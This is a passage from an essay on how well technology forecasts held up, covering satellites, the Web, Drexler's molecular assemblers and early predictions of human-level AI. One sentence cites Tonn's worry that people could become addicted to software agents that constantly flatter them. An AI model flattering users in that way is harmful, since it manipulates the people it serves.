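The radio half of the combination was ready in 1945, but the rockets were far too weak. The largest, the German V-2, could reach space but could not put anything into orbit. Cold War missile programmes paid for bigger ones. Clarke had also pictured the stations with living quarters and a crew, which would have needed regular supply flights. Radio equipment at that time ran on vacuum tubes, which burn out. The transistor, invented in 1947, and the solar cell let engineers build small relays that worked for years without repair. An advance that Clarke hadn't counted on removed the hardest requirement on his list. (His overall record was much less impressive.)

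In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates described a "wallet PC" that would fit in a pocket, send messages, store photographs, find its position by satellite and connect to a worldwide network. Quartz compares it with the iPhone of 2007 and judges that he got the concept right but the timing somewhat wrong. Gates expected mobile video to stay expensive for a while and thought phones would keep looking much the same.

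All the parts existed in 1995, and IBM had begun selling a brick-sized touchscreen phone with e-mail and a calendar the year before. Gates mostly had to assume that electronics would keep getting smaller and cheaper and that wireless networks would get faster. Microsoft did not benefit much from his being right. Nokia also planned to merge the phone with the computer, but it too benefited little in the end, losing the market to Apple and Samsung.

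### A merger that forecasters missed

The technologies the Web needed were all known by the 1980s. Computers of different makes could exchange data over the internet, programmers had experimented with documents that linked to one another, and people were buying personal computers. Yet in July 1995 Bob Lucky, a vice president at Bellcore, which did research for the regional telephone companies, asked, "if we couldn't predict the Web, what good are we?" *The Revolution Yet to Happen* includes the remark in a list of famous failures of prediction.

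Newspaper coverage suggests that people had been paying more attention to videotex than to the internet. Carey and Elton searched 27 American newspapers from 1980 to 1992 and found 1,066 articles that mentioned videotex, but only 493 that mentioned the internet or the two research networks it grew out of.

*Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) uses patents to separate innovations that people had long awaited from ones that surprised them. Flying cars, if they become a reality, will belong to the first group. The Web belongs to both. Many people had predicted that homes would get information and shop through a computer network, and companies had lost fortunes trying to provide these services. But they did not foresee that the network would take the form of millions of linked pages on computers with no central control.

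### What separated the cases

| Case | Components at the time | Shared driver | In charge | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture telephone, 1969 | Working, but transmission cost too much | Cheaper electronics | AT&T | Weak until calls were nearly free |
| Videotex, early 1980s | Working, but rare in homes | Cheaper electronics | Telephone companies and publishers | Mainly for messages |
| Relay satellites, 1945 | Radio ready, rockets too weak | Military spending on rockets | Governments and a few companies | Existing calls and broadcasts |
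| Wallet PC, 1995 | Working, but bulky and expensive | Cheaper, smaller electronics | Nobody | Strong |
| The Web, largely missed | Working | Cheaper computers and connections | Nobody | Strong |

In these cases, the maturity of the components was a poor guide to whether a forecast would come true. Clarke's forecast, which most needed new technology, came true ahead of schedule, while the picture telephone failed despite having a complete working system. Noll's checklist for new products, which Carey and Elton describe, helps explain this. A product has to succeed in five areas: technology, finance, regulation, management and consumers. Counting missing breakthroughs covers only the first. Even with a 90% chance in each area, given success in the others, a product would have only a 59% chance of succeeding overall.

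Having one organization in charge didn't reliably help either. AT&T controlled the wires, the switches and the sets, so it could build Picturephone without persuading anyone else, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Noll believed that once senior managers had committed to a product, the company's market researchers would report only good news. For satellites, as for the Apollo programme, public money mattered more than unified control, because it paid for rockets that no telephone company would have developed alone.

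Cheaper electronics helped in four of the five cases, including the two that disappointed people at first. They eventually made video calls and online services affordable for almost everyone, but later than AT&T had predicted. Technologies that share a driver are likely to merge in the long run. To predict the year, a forecaster also has to know how far prices must fall, and the experts on videotex were badly wrong about that. Some companies thought that because businesses paid $100 an hour to search a database, families would see $12 an hour as a bargain.

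The most useful difference between these cases may be whose habits had to change. Telephone companies could send calls through satellites without customers having to replace their telephones. A Picturephone was of little use until the owner's friends and colleagues had one too. The smartphone avoided this problem because it could call any existing telephone from the start.

The combination of rockets and radio that worked for Clarke failed when it depended on new customers. In 1998, Wall Street analysts expected 30 million people to be using satellite telephones by 2006, but only about half a million were. Both technologies had been reliable for decades, but ordinary mobile phones had already taken most of the market.

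In the early 1980s, the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told AT&T that the world would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The United States alone had 106 million that year. Acting on that advice, AT&T left the business, and it later paid about $16 billion to re-enter it. The consultants seem to have thought of the mobile phone mainly as a tool for emergency calls.

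## Nanotechnology forecasts since 1986

Unlike the satellite telephone, nanotechnology still lacked nearly all of its parts when people began to predict when it would arrive. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny machines that would join molecular building blocks under digital control and make products with every atom in its intended place. Forty years later, nobody has built such a machine. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), the book claimed that these machines could build anything without pollution, give people near-immortality and open the solar system to settlement.

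### How an assembler would work

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would follow a program to build products by positioning molecules or atoms. Chemists usually mix reactants in a liquid and let heat knock them together at random, so they have to choose molecules that will react in the right place by themselves. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule on the end of an arm and bring it to the spot on the product where it should react. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.

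One of his proposed reactions adds a single carbon atom. The arm holds the atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained part of the product, where it bonds at once. The arm then turns 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon behind.

Engineers needed at least six advances beyond the laboratory work of 1986 to make the products described in the book. This count is rough, and a stricter researcher could split most of the six into separate advances.

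| Advance | In 1986 | Needed for Drexler's products |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Microscopes could show single atoms, but nobody had deliberately moved one into place | Arms that place molecules precisely, up to a million times a second |
| Reactive tools | None | Tips that pick up a molecule, bond it to the product and let go |
| Error control | Only in living cells | Very few mistakes, and designs that still work despite them |
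| Design software | Models of fairly small molecules | Designs for machines with millions of atoms or more |
| Self-replication | Only in living cells | Factories that can build more factories |
| Scale-up | None | Trillions of arms working together, with supplies and cooling |

Error control is hard because the chances of success at each step multiply. If one step in a million goes wrong, a part made in a million steps has about a 37% chance of being perfect, and a part made in ten million steps has almost no chance. Drexler answers that each step could be about as reliable as a switching operation in a computer, and that engineers would build in spare parts.

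Self-replication matters because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that added a million a second would need 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Building it in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms, and the only obvious way to get so many is to have machines make more machines. Starting with one machine, 44 doublings would be enough.

The size of each assembler also affects how long building takes, as Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, pointed out in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. A coffee cup could hold billions of assemblers if each fit into a cubic micron, but only a few hundred if each needed a cubic centimetre, and building anything one atom at a time would then take years.

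These six requirements are related. Cheaper computing helps with design and control, and self-replication would achieve much of the scale-up. Self-replication also became easier to achieve as Drexler revised his plans. In his 1986 book he warned of assemblers that copied themselves, but by 2003 he was describing desktop factories with conveyors and fixed arms, and no free-roaming machines. The factories would still have to build other factories, but they wouldn't have to survive and find materials in the open.

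### What Drexler said was possible, and when

Much of Drexler's work made no forecast in the sense used here. His 1985 talk *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* described a technology that seemed clearly able to let people live indefinitely in perfect health. He presented this as an engineer's view of what could be built, and in the 2003 exchange he compared such studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik.

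That comparison is fair to him, and it shows that calling something possible implies little about when it will happen. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation for reaching space by rocket in 1903, and Sputnik flew 54 years later. Mullins's rules would exclude a claim like Tsiolkovsky's from any hit rate because it has no time frame. Drexler quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

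But Drexler also named dates, and his record there is mixed. His best forecast is in the 1986 book, where he expected a global hypertext system, meaning documents that link to one another across a computer network, within about ten years. The World Wide Web, which most forecasters missed, became public in 1991 and had millions of users by 1996. (Under the 30% rule the window runs from 1993 to 1999, so a scorer who dated the event to 1991 would count the forecast as wrong.)

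Drexler's 1993 forecast in Wired magazine did much worse. Elon University's database of old predictions about the internet includes the full text. He wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to devices the size of molecules around 2015, which would need about as much energy to switch as a molecule has in its vibrations. With such devices, he said, a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket.

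The fastest computer of 1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would do 60 quadrillion. A good phone in 2015 did a few hundred billion, as many as several of those supercomputers, and phones ten years later matched a few dozen. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least ten thousand, even with ten extra years. Transistors did get very small, with some parts less than ten nanometres wide by 2015, but each one still took hundreds of times more energy to switch than Drexler had expected.

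He had presented this as the continuation of a trend, but ordinary chips could not improve that far, because the final gains required a new kind of device made from molecules. Kurzweil's forecast of nanotube computers by 2019 had the same weakness.

The same author was right about the Web and wrong about molecular computers. He understood both subjects well, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. The Web combined existing technologies, while molecular computers needed parts that nobody could make. Two forecasts are a tiny sample, but they fit the idea that forecasters have the most trouble predicting when missing components will become available.

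### Two sets of dates from 1995

Other experts were at least as optimistic. In 1995 Wired asked the chemist Robert Birge, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, Drexler and Smalley when several milestones in nanotechnology would arrive. Their average date for the first assembler was 2011, and the latest was 2025.

All five dates have now passed. If their average is treated as one forecast made 16 years ahead, its window under the 30% rule ran from about 2006 to 2016, and it clearly failed. The window for the 2025 forecast runs from 2016 to 2034, so Mullins could not count it as wrong for another eight years.

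The experts also forecast when machines would be able to repair living cells. Drexler expected this three years after the assembler, and Hall forty years after. They differed on how much work would remain once assemblers existed. Drexler expected engineers to design products in advance, so the first assemblers could build them almost at once. In the probability model's terms, he treated the assembler as a shared driver that would bring everything else with it. But a cell repair machine also has to recognize damage, and biologists would have to work out what each kind of cell looks like when healthy. Doctors would then need to test the machines on patients. An assembler would help with little of this, so Hall's forty years look more reasonable than Drexler's three, though neither forecast can be tested yet.

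Birge and Smalley both expected cell repair before the nanocomputer, a computer with parts the size of molecules. That order makes no sense in Drexler's scheme, because a machine small enough to work inside a cell needs an even smaller computer to direct it. Perhaps the two chemists were thinking of something more modest, such as a drug that fixes one kind of damage. If so, the five experts' dates for cell repair refer to different technologies.

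Smalley's answers make it more likely that the five experts had different machines in mind, in which case an average of their dates doesn't mean much. In 1995 he gave a date for the assembler no later than 2025, which implied that somebody would build one. In 1997 he told Pescovitz that there was no sensible way to tell when the field would take off, and in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers of Drexler's kind could not work. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant a different kind of assembler in 1995.

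Drexler made a bolder set of forecasts the same year, as one of seven Extropians, members of an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts, who put dates on a list of developments that included indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines for mining asteroids. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok scored the forecasts in 2023 and ranked Drexler's last. Drexler had expected that by 2026 there would be full assemblers, revived cryonics patients, human minds copied into computers, and a large share of the economy off Earth.

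None of this has happened, but the four mistakes are connected. Reviving a frozen patient would require machines that repair cells, and Drexler thought those would require assemblers. He also expected assemblers to make spaceflight cheap and to help with scanning brains. Without assemblers, the other three forecasts fail too. Drexler came last out of seven because he was very wrong about assemblers and based much of his forecast on them.

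The measure suggested earlier, the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, is so far known only to be at least one for Drexler's forecast. If everything on his list arrived by the 2050s, the ratio would be about two, which is a respectable error. It could also turn out to be ten, or infinite if some items never arrive. Drexler seems to have learned from this, since he has mostly stopped giving dates.

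### The convergence report of 2002

Drexler focused on one machine, but American officials made forecasts about whole fields. In 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, the study of how minds work. The four are usually called NBIC. *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2005) later restated the conference's argument that complex molecules, the working parts of cells, and the smallest components of computers all have sizes between 1 and 100 nanometres, so scientists who can control matter at that scale can use the same tools in all four fields.

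The 2002 conference report listed twenty ways the convergence of technologies could benefit people within 10 to 20 years (2012 to 2022). Six of them give a fair idea of the range. The selection and scoring are rough, and the selection is probably somewhat biased because the outcomes were already known.

| Expected benefit | Mainly depended on | By 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant access to information from anywhere | Cheaper electronics and wireless networks | Happened for most people |
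| Comfortable wearable sensors for health and surroundings | Cheaper, smaller electronics | Happened for health, less so for surroundings |
| Cooperation across barriers of language and distance | Cheaper computing and better language software | Largely happened |
| Fast links between brains and machines, used in factories and cars | Safe electrodes, surgery and a way to read the signals | Small medical trials only |
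| Bodies that are easier to repair and resist ageing | Many medical advances | Had not happened |
| Profitable use of resources from the Moon, Mars or asteroids | Cheap launches, robots and buyers | Had not happened |

The forecasts that relied on a falling price did best, as in the Kahn and Wiener list that Albright reviewed. Albright also wrote a chapter for Bainbridge and Roco on drawing up roadmaps that link research to its intended products. The brain link had also been forecast before. The 2002 report expected it by about the same date as RAND's science panel had, with nearly forty more years of evidence.

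Whether the successes count as convergence depends on the definition. A phone contains transistors well under 100 nanometres wide, so by the NBIC definition it is a product of nanotechnology. Bainbridge and Roco also describe much of biotechnology as a variant of nanotechnology, partly because a DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres across. Under a definition that broad, the fields had already merged by 2002, so the forecast could hardly fail. The stronger claim, that a common science of the nanoscale would cause breakthroughs in medicine and the mind, has been much less successful.

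A few of the volume's undated expectations can also be checked. Bainbridge and Roco thought that chips would develop from thin layers into three-dimensional structures, which has happened. They also mentioned nanoparticles as carriers for drugs, and nanoparticles made of fat later carried the active ingredient of the main Covid-19 vaccines. They were more tentative about using electron spin, light or quantum states instead of electric charge to carry information, and ordinary computers still rely on charge. They noted that researchers were trying to build transistors from carbon nanotubes, and such transistors are still experimental.

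In the volume's final chapter, Bruce Tonn, a social scientist, wondered whether people could become addicted to software agents that constantly praised and flattered them. His guess did not depend on nanotechnology, and it is now a common worry about chatbots.

One chapter proposes measuring convergence by patents, government spending, university programmes and alliances between firms. These figures are easier to collect than the dates of breakthroughs, but they measure effort rather than results. If a government funds a convergence programme because of a forecast, the increased spending will make the forecast appear to be coming true, even if no new product results.

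### What laboratories can build now

Researchers can now do several of the things that Drexler needed, but they do them with different tools that don't yet work together.

The most precise tool is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle that ends in a single atom. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 1999 chemists in the United States used a needle to join a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, which is a simple form of mechanosynthesis.

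The most useful application so far is in experimental quantum computers. Engineers cover a silicon surface with hydrogen and use the needle to knock off hydrogen atoms at chosen spots. They then let in a gas containing phosphorus, which sticks only where the hydrogen is missing, and bury the result under more silicon. In 2012, an Australian group used this method to make a transistor out of a single phosphorus atom, and it has since made small circuits. The method is slow, produces a pattern in one thin layer, and places only a few kinds of atom.

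Self-assembly offers less of this control but produces many more copies. Since 2006 researchers have been able to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any small shape by adding a couple of hundred short strands that pin it together. A test tube yields billions of copies, accurate to a few nanometres, although many have defects. Proteins are more versatile, and AI programs have made it routine to design new ones. Part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized this work. Of the six advances, design software has progressed the most, which is one reason some writers expect advanced AI to build nanotechnology.

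The closest thing to a small assembler may be a molecule that a British group made in 2013. A ring threaded on a molecular track moves along it, picking up amino acids in order and joining them into a chain. Each link takes many hours, whereas a bacterial ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, adds more than ten a second. The molecule can join only the few amino acids already loaded on its track.

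No laboratory has a machine that can build a wide range of products atom by atom, let alone one that can copy itself. The needles can put an atom where the operator wants it, but nobody knows how to run trillions of them at once. Self-assembly produces enormous numbers of structures, but mostly from the soft, water-based materials that cells also use. In 2003 Drexler proposed getting from self-assembly to positional control in stages. Engineers would use self-assembly to build molecular machines that work in liquid, use those machines to gain some control over position, and then use that control to build better machines. Most of the first stage now exists, and the British machine may be an early sign of the second.

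### Whether the chemistry would work

One explanation for why no one has built an assembler is that it is physically impossible. Smalley made the best-known argument for this view, first in *Scientific American* and then in an exchange of letters with Drexler that Baum introduced in the magazine of the American Chemical Society.

Smalley began with two problems he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. He had explained in 1997 that when a new atom joins a structure, the 10 or 20 atoms around it also have to move in a particular way. Each can move in three directions, so a machine would need many fingers to control up to 60 separate motions. Fingers are made of atoms too, so there would not be room for enough of them. The atom being placed would also stick to the finger instead of the product.

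Drexler replied that no assembler he had proposed had such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so a machine can move the whole molecule and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction. Ribosomes prove that this is possible, since they build proteins without fingers. Drexler was right on this point. The 1999 experiment with carbon monoxide and iron had already shown that a single needle can make a chosen bond, although it worked near absolute zero and with an unusually simple molecule.

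Smalley then changed his argument. If the machine works like a ribosome, he wrote, it needs enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and enzymes work only in water. A machine restricted to water could make wood and flesh but not steel, copper or a silicon crystal, so it could not make radios, lasers or fast memory chips. To work without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

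The claim that enzymes work only in water goes too far, since experiments in the 1980s had shown that some keep working in organic solvents with almost no water. Drexler did not plan to use enzymes anyway. He argued that holding the reactants in place achieves much of what an enzyme does, because it keeps molecules from reacting in unwanted ways and lets the right ones collide at the best angle over a trillion times a second. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose a different target.

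Smalley's most serious objection, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but most of the time it will be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions and products would work reliably. If he was right, engineers could build a kind of assembler, but it would make only a few simple materials and probably couldn't make another assembler.

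Neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle this in 2003, because only experiments could show how long the list is. Drexler pointed to calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which he said had withstood a decade of scrutiny. Smalley offered no calculations in return. But few chemists had tried to refute the book in detail, and even an unrefuted design may not work.

Commentators often judged the exchange as a contest. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, emphasized that Smalley now accepted that assemblers could use something like enzymes. He did write this, but he thought it would limit them to the materials of biology. The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, held that nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler that held up. That seems right about Smalley's objection to molecular "fingers", but too generous to Drexler on the number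 of usable reactions.

In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council examined Drexler's idea at the request of Congress. This was more or less the independent review he had asked for. The committee found that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed they would achieve in practice. It recommended experiments. These questions remain largely unresolved, which counts against confident dates from either side.

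### Whether the money went elsewhere

Drexler has a different explanation. The United States began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 with plans to spend billions of dollars, and other countries followed. According to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, the new nanotechnology establishment projected a trillion-dollar market within ten years. Drexler writes that this only looked, from a distance, like a programme to build what the book had described.

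Most of the money went to new materials, coatings, sensors, electronics and medicine. The New Atlantis argues that politicians didn't realize this, and that lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's factories, while industry representatives had much more modest products in mind, such as stain-resistant trousers. The journal supports Drexler, and its account can't establish what every lawmaker believed, but the word's two meanings certainly helped nanotechnology get funding.

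Smalley, a leading advocate of the national programme, also had an interest in the outcome. Baum reports that he believed talk of dangerous self-copying machines threatened public support for the programme. Drexler answered that the possible dangers made research more urgent. If scientists who wanted grants had a reason to avoid assemblers, the lack of experiments is weak evidence about whether the experiments would have worked.

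A shortage of money probably slowed progress, but it is a weaker excuse for the forecasts than it seems. In 1993 Drexler wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to molecular devices by around 2015, and he did not make this conditional on funding. Ten years later he wrote that molecular manufacturing would take a deliberate engineering programme and could never come from uncoordinated science projects. If that is correct, his 1993 forecast should have allowed for the chance that no government would pay for such a programme.

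It is also unclear whether a large programme would have succeeded by 2015. Drexler compared his studies to calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. But when that project began in 1942, physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory and measured the neutrons released, so the main remaining questions were about quantity and engineering. A comparable programme for assemblers in the 1990s would have started before anyone had moved a silicon atom in and out of a surface by mechanical force, so its researchers would first have had to discover the basic reactions.

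### How surprising the delay is

A long delay needs no special explanation if six advances all have to arrive. If each independently had an even chance of arriving within 20 years of 1986, under the exponential model used earlier, the chance that all six had arrived would be about 6% by 2015 and about 18% by 2026. The median date for all six to have arrived would be 2050.

The failure is therefore also only weak evidence that assemblers are impossible. If they are impossible, nobody will have built one by 2026, but if they are possible and the model is right, there was still an 82% chance that nobody would have. The lack of an assembler therefore favours "impossible" over "possible" by only about 1.2 to 1. With a more optimistic median of ten years for each advance, the ratio rises to about 3 to 1, so people who expected quick progress have more reason to doubt that assemblers are possible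 than people who expected slow progress.

The real advances were not independent, since several benefited from cheaper computing, and Drexler's plan offered more than one way to start. Both facts should have made the assembler arrive sooner than the model implies. The components are more informative when considered separately. Positioning arrived within a few years of the book, shape-making with DNA after twenty years, and good software for designing proteins after about thirty-five. The reactive tools have made the least progress. Chemists have a handful of demonstrations on a few surfaces, far short of the set of dependable reactions that a factory would need.

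Smalley's last objection could explain this, but so could a lack of funding to develop the tools. The number of required steps explains why the forecast dates were too early, even if Smalley and Drexler were both right about everything else. To find out whether the obstacle is chemistry or funding, somebody would have to pay a laboratory to try a few dozen of the reactions that Drexler and his colleagues have proposed and publish how many of them work.

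## Twentieth-century forecasts of human-level AI

Much of what the first AI researchers hoped for now exists, so their forecasts are easier to learn from than those for assemblers. It is possible to see how much later the technology arrived than they forecast and which missing parts delayed it. By late 2026, AI models could hold a conversation, recognize what was in a photograph and solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. They still fell short of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of mental work that people can.

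### Simon and Newell's ten years

The most famous forecasts are in Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a talk that the economist Herbert Simon gave at a banquet for operations researchers in November 1957. Within ten years, he and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted, a computer would:

- be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
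- write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value

They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", a prediction that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the grounds Simon gave. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of theorems, and others played checkers, designed small motors and composed music. Simon admitted that there were still very few successful examples. But he and Newell thought they already had the elements of a general theory of problem solving by rules of thumb, so they believed the main breakthrough had already happened.

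None of these forecasts clearly came true within the 1964 to 1970 window that the 30% rule gives them. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true, four times as long as predicted. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed the progress to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, so the missing part was mostly computing power. Deep Blue could only play chess, although some early researchers had believed that whoever solved chess would have found the core of human thought.

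The date when the theorem forecast came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they devised the proof and used a computer to check its many cases. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks and found a proof itself, for a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. People had supplied the conjecture, though, and few would have called it important. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. This case fits the forecast's wording best, because the model found both the result, which contradicted Erdős, and the proof. Depending on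 which of the three dates is used, the wait was about two, four or seven times as long as forecast.

Nobody can say when the music forecast came true, because it is unclear how many critics have to agree. A competent judge had told Simon that the computer music of 1957 was already aesthetically interesting. The psychology forecast needed the least new technology, but it failed. Like Picturephone, it needed people to change their habits.

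In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) jokingly advised would-be forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. He had a point about their incentives.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In a study of early AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) traced how Good's predicted dates changed.

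| Year | What Good expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, by about 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probably than not | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | The same, in about 1994, give or take ten years | 14 to 34 |

Good thought the machine's designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. He also thought the machine would probably have to do a huge number of things in parallel. He was right about the parallel hardware, since AI models run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. But so far engineers have not needed a theory of the brain. They borrowed a loose picture of neurons and built models that learn the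 rest from examples.

No machine met Good's definition by 2000, and none had by late 2026, although AI had surpassed nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics. The wait has already lasted at least 1.7 times the 35 years he allowed. Still, "more probable than not" could mean a 55% chance, and one miss at those odds is weak evidence about his judgment.

### Minsky and the survey of 1972

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He pointed to machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language, and he seems to have assumed that all of these abilities would keep improving. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast was due between 1992 and 1997, and it failed. A generous scorer might say it is coming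 true now, about two generations after he made it.

People more often quote a bolder forecast from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the reporter, who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor was fit to explore the Moon. Minsky may never have made this forecast, in which case it should not count against AI forecasters.

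A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. About 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later than that. The first two groups were too optimistic, since the 50 years ended in 2022, but the largest group could still be right. These scientists were much more cautious than the few colleagues who made public predictions.

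John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence, was one of the few who tried to count the missing breakthroughs. In 1977 he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. That range is nearly useless for planning, but it may have been more honest about the uncertainty than any other forecast of the decade.

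### Moravec's hardware dates

Moravec took the opposite view to McCarthy. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimates how much computing the brain does, then extrapolates the falling price of computing to predict when a cheap machine will match it.

The estimate starts with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. It covers about a million points ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need about 100 trillion:

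1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

In Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he describes how his dates had moved.

| When | Computing needed (per second) | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations | In about ten years, with an effort like Apollo |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

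The first date depended on public money that never came. The other two were roughly right. Grace (2015) found that hardware prices were close to Moravec's trend, and on her figures 10 trillion operations a second cost roughly $13,000. The 1988 forecast therefore came true a few years early, but within the 30% window around 2025, the midpoint of his two dates. Graphics cards costing about $1,000 reached roughly the 1998 target in the mid-2020s, though only for work that can be split into many parallel parts.

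Moravec's forecast depended not only on the price of computers but also on software improving as the hardware did. His best evidence that it would was the period from 1960 to 1990. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but tight budgets and a growing number of research groups kept the machines that AI researchers used at about a million instructions a second, barely enough to match an insect on his scale. Once researchers had faster machines, programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles. On this account, Simon and Minsky were wrong mainly because they expected human-level thought from computers that were far too slow for it.

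In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether computing power sets the pace of AI. If it does, he asked, why not fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain? Moravec's article had wrongly assumed that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. Companies now spend far more than that on training one model, because they can run copies of it for millions of people. Moravec had already pointed out that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they learn.

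He was also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, forecasts four generations of robots. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would climb stairs and handle most everyday objects. Robots that could reason and understand ordinary language would come last, between 2030 and 2040. In fact, chatbots handled language well by 2022, while a robot that can reliably handle most everyday objects is still missing. (A year later, Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, gave the last generation ten times as much computing power and kept the same dates, so the hardware may not have determined them as strictly as he suggested.)

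### Ninety-five dated predictions

These forecasters are a poor sample because they are famous. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave even odds, or the median prediction from a group. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, so the results mix predictions about somewhat different kinds of AI.

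The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But about a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

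Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Even if correct, this would have shown only that the two groups predicted similar dates. Most of those dates were still in the future, so nobody could yet tell whose were more accurate. The finding was also wrong, and Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading the spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) confirmed this in a post with the same title, noting that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

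Grace's research group, AI Impacts, then cleaned the collection, keeping 65 of the 95 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The median predicted date stayed at 2030, while the average moved from 2040 to 2046.

In the cleaned data, futurists and people working specifically on human-level AI tend to be decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. People probably join a field partly because they expect it to succeed soon. Who speaks up matters too, since surveys give dates roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements do. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection therefore can't show what experts in general believed.

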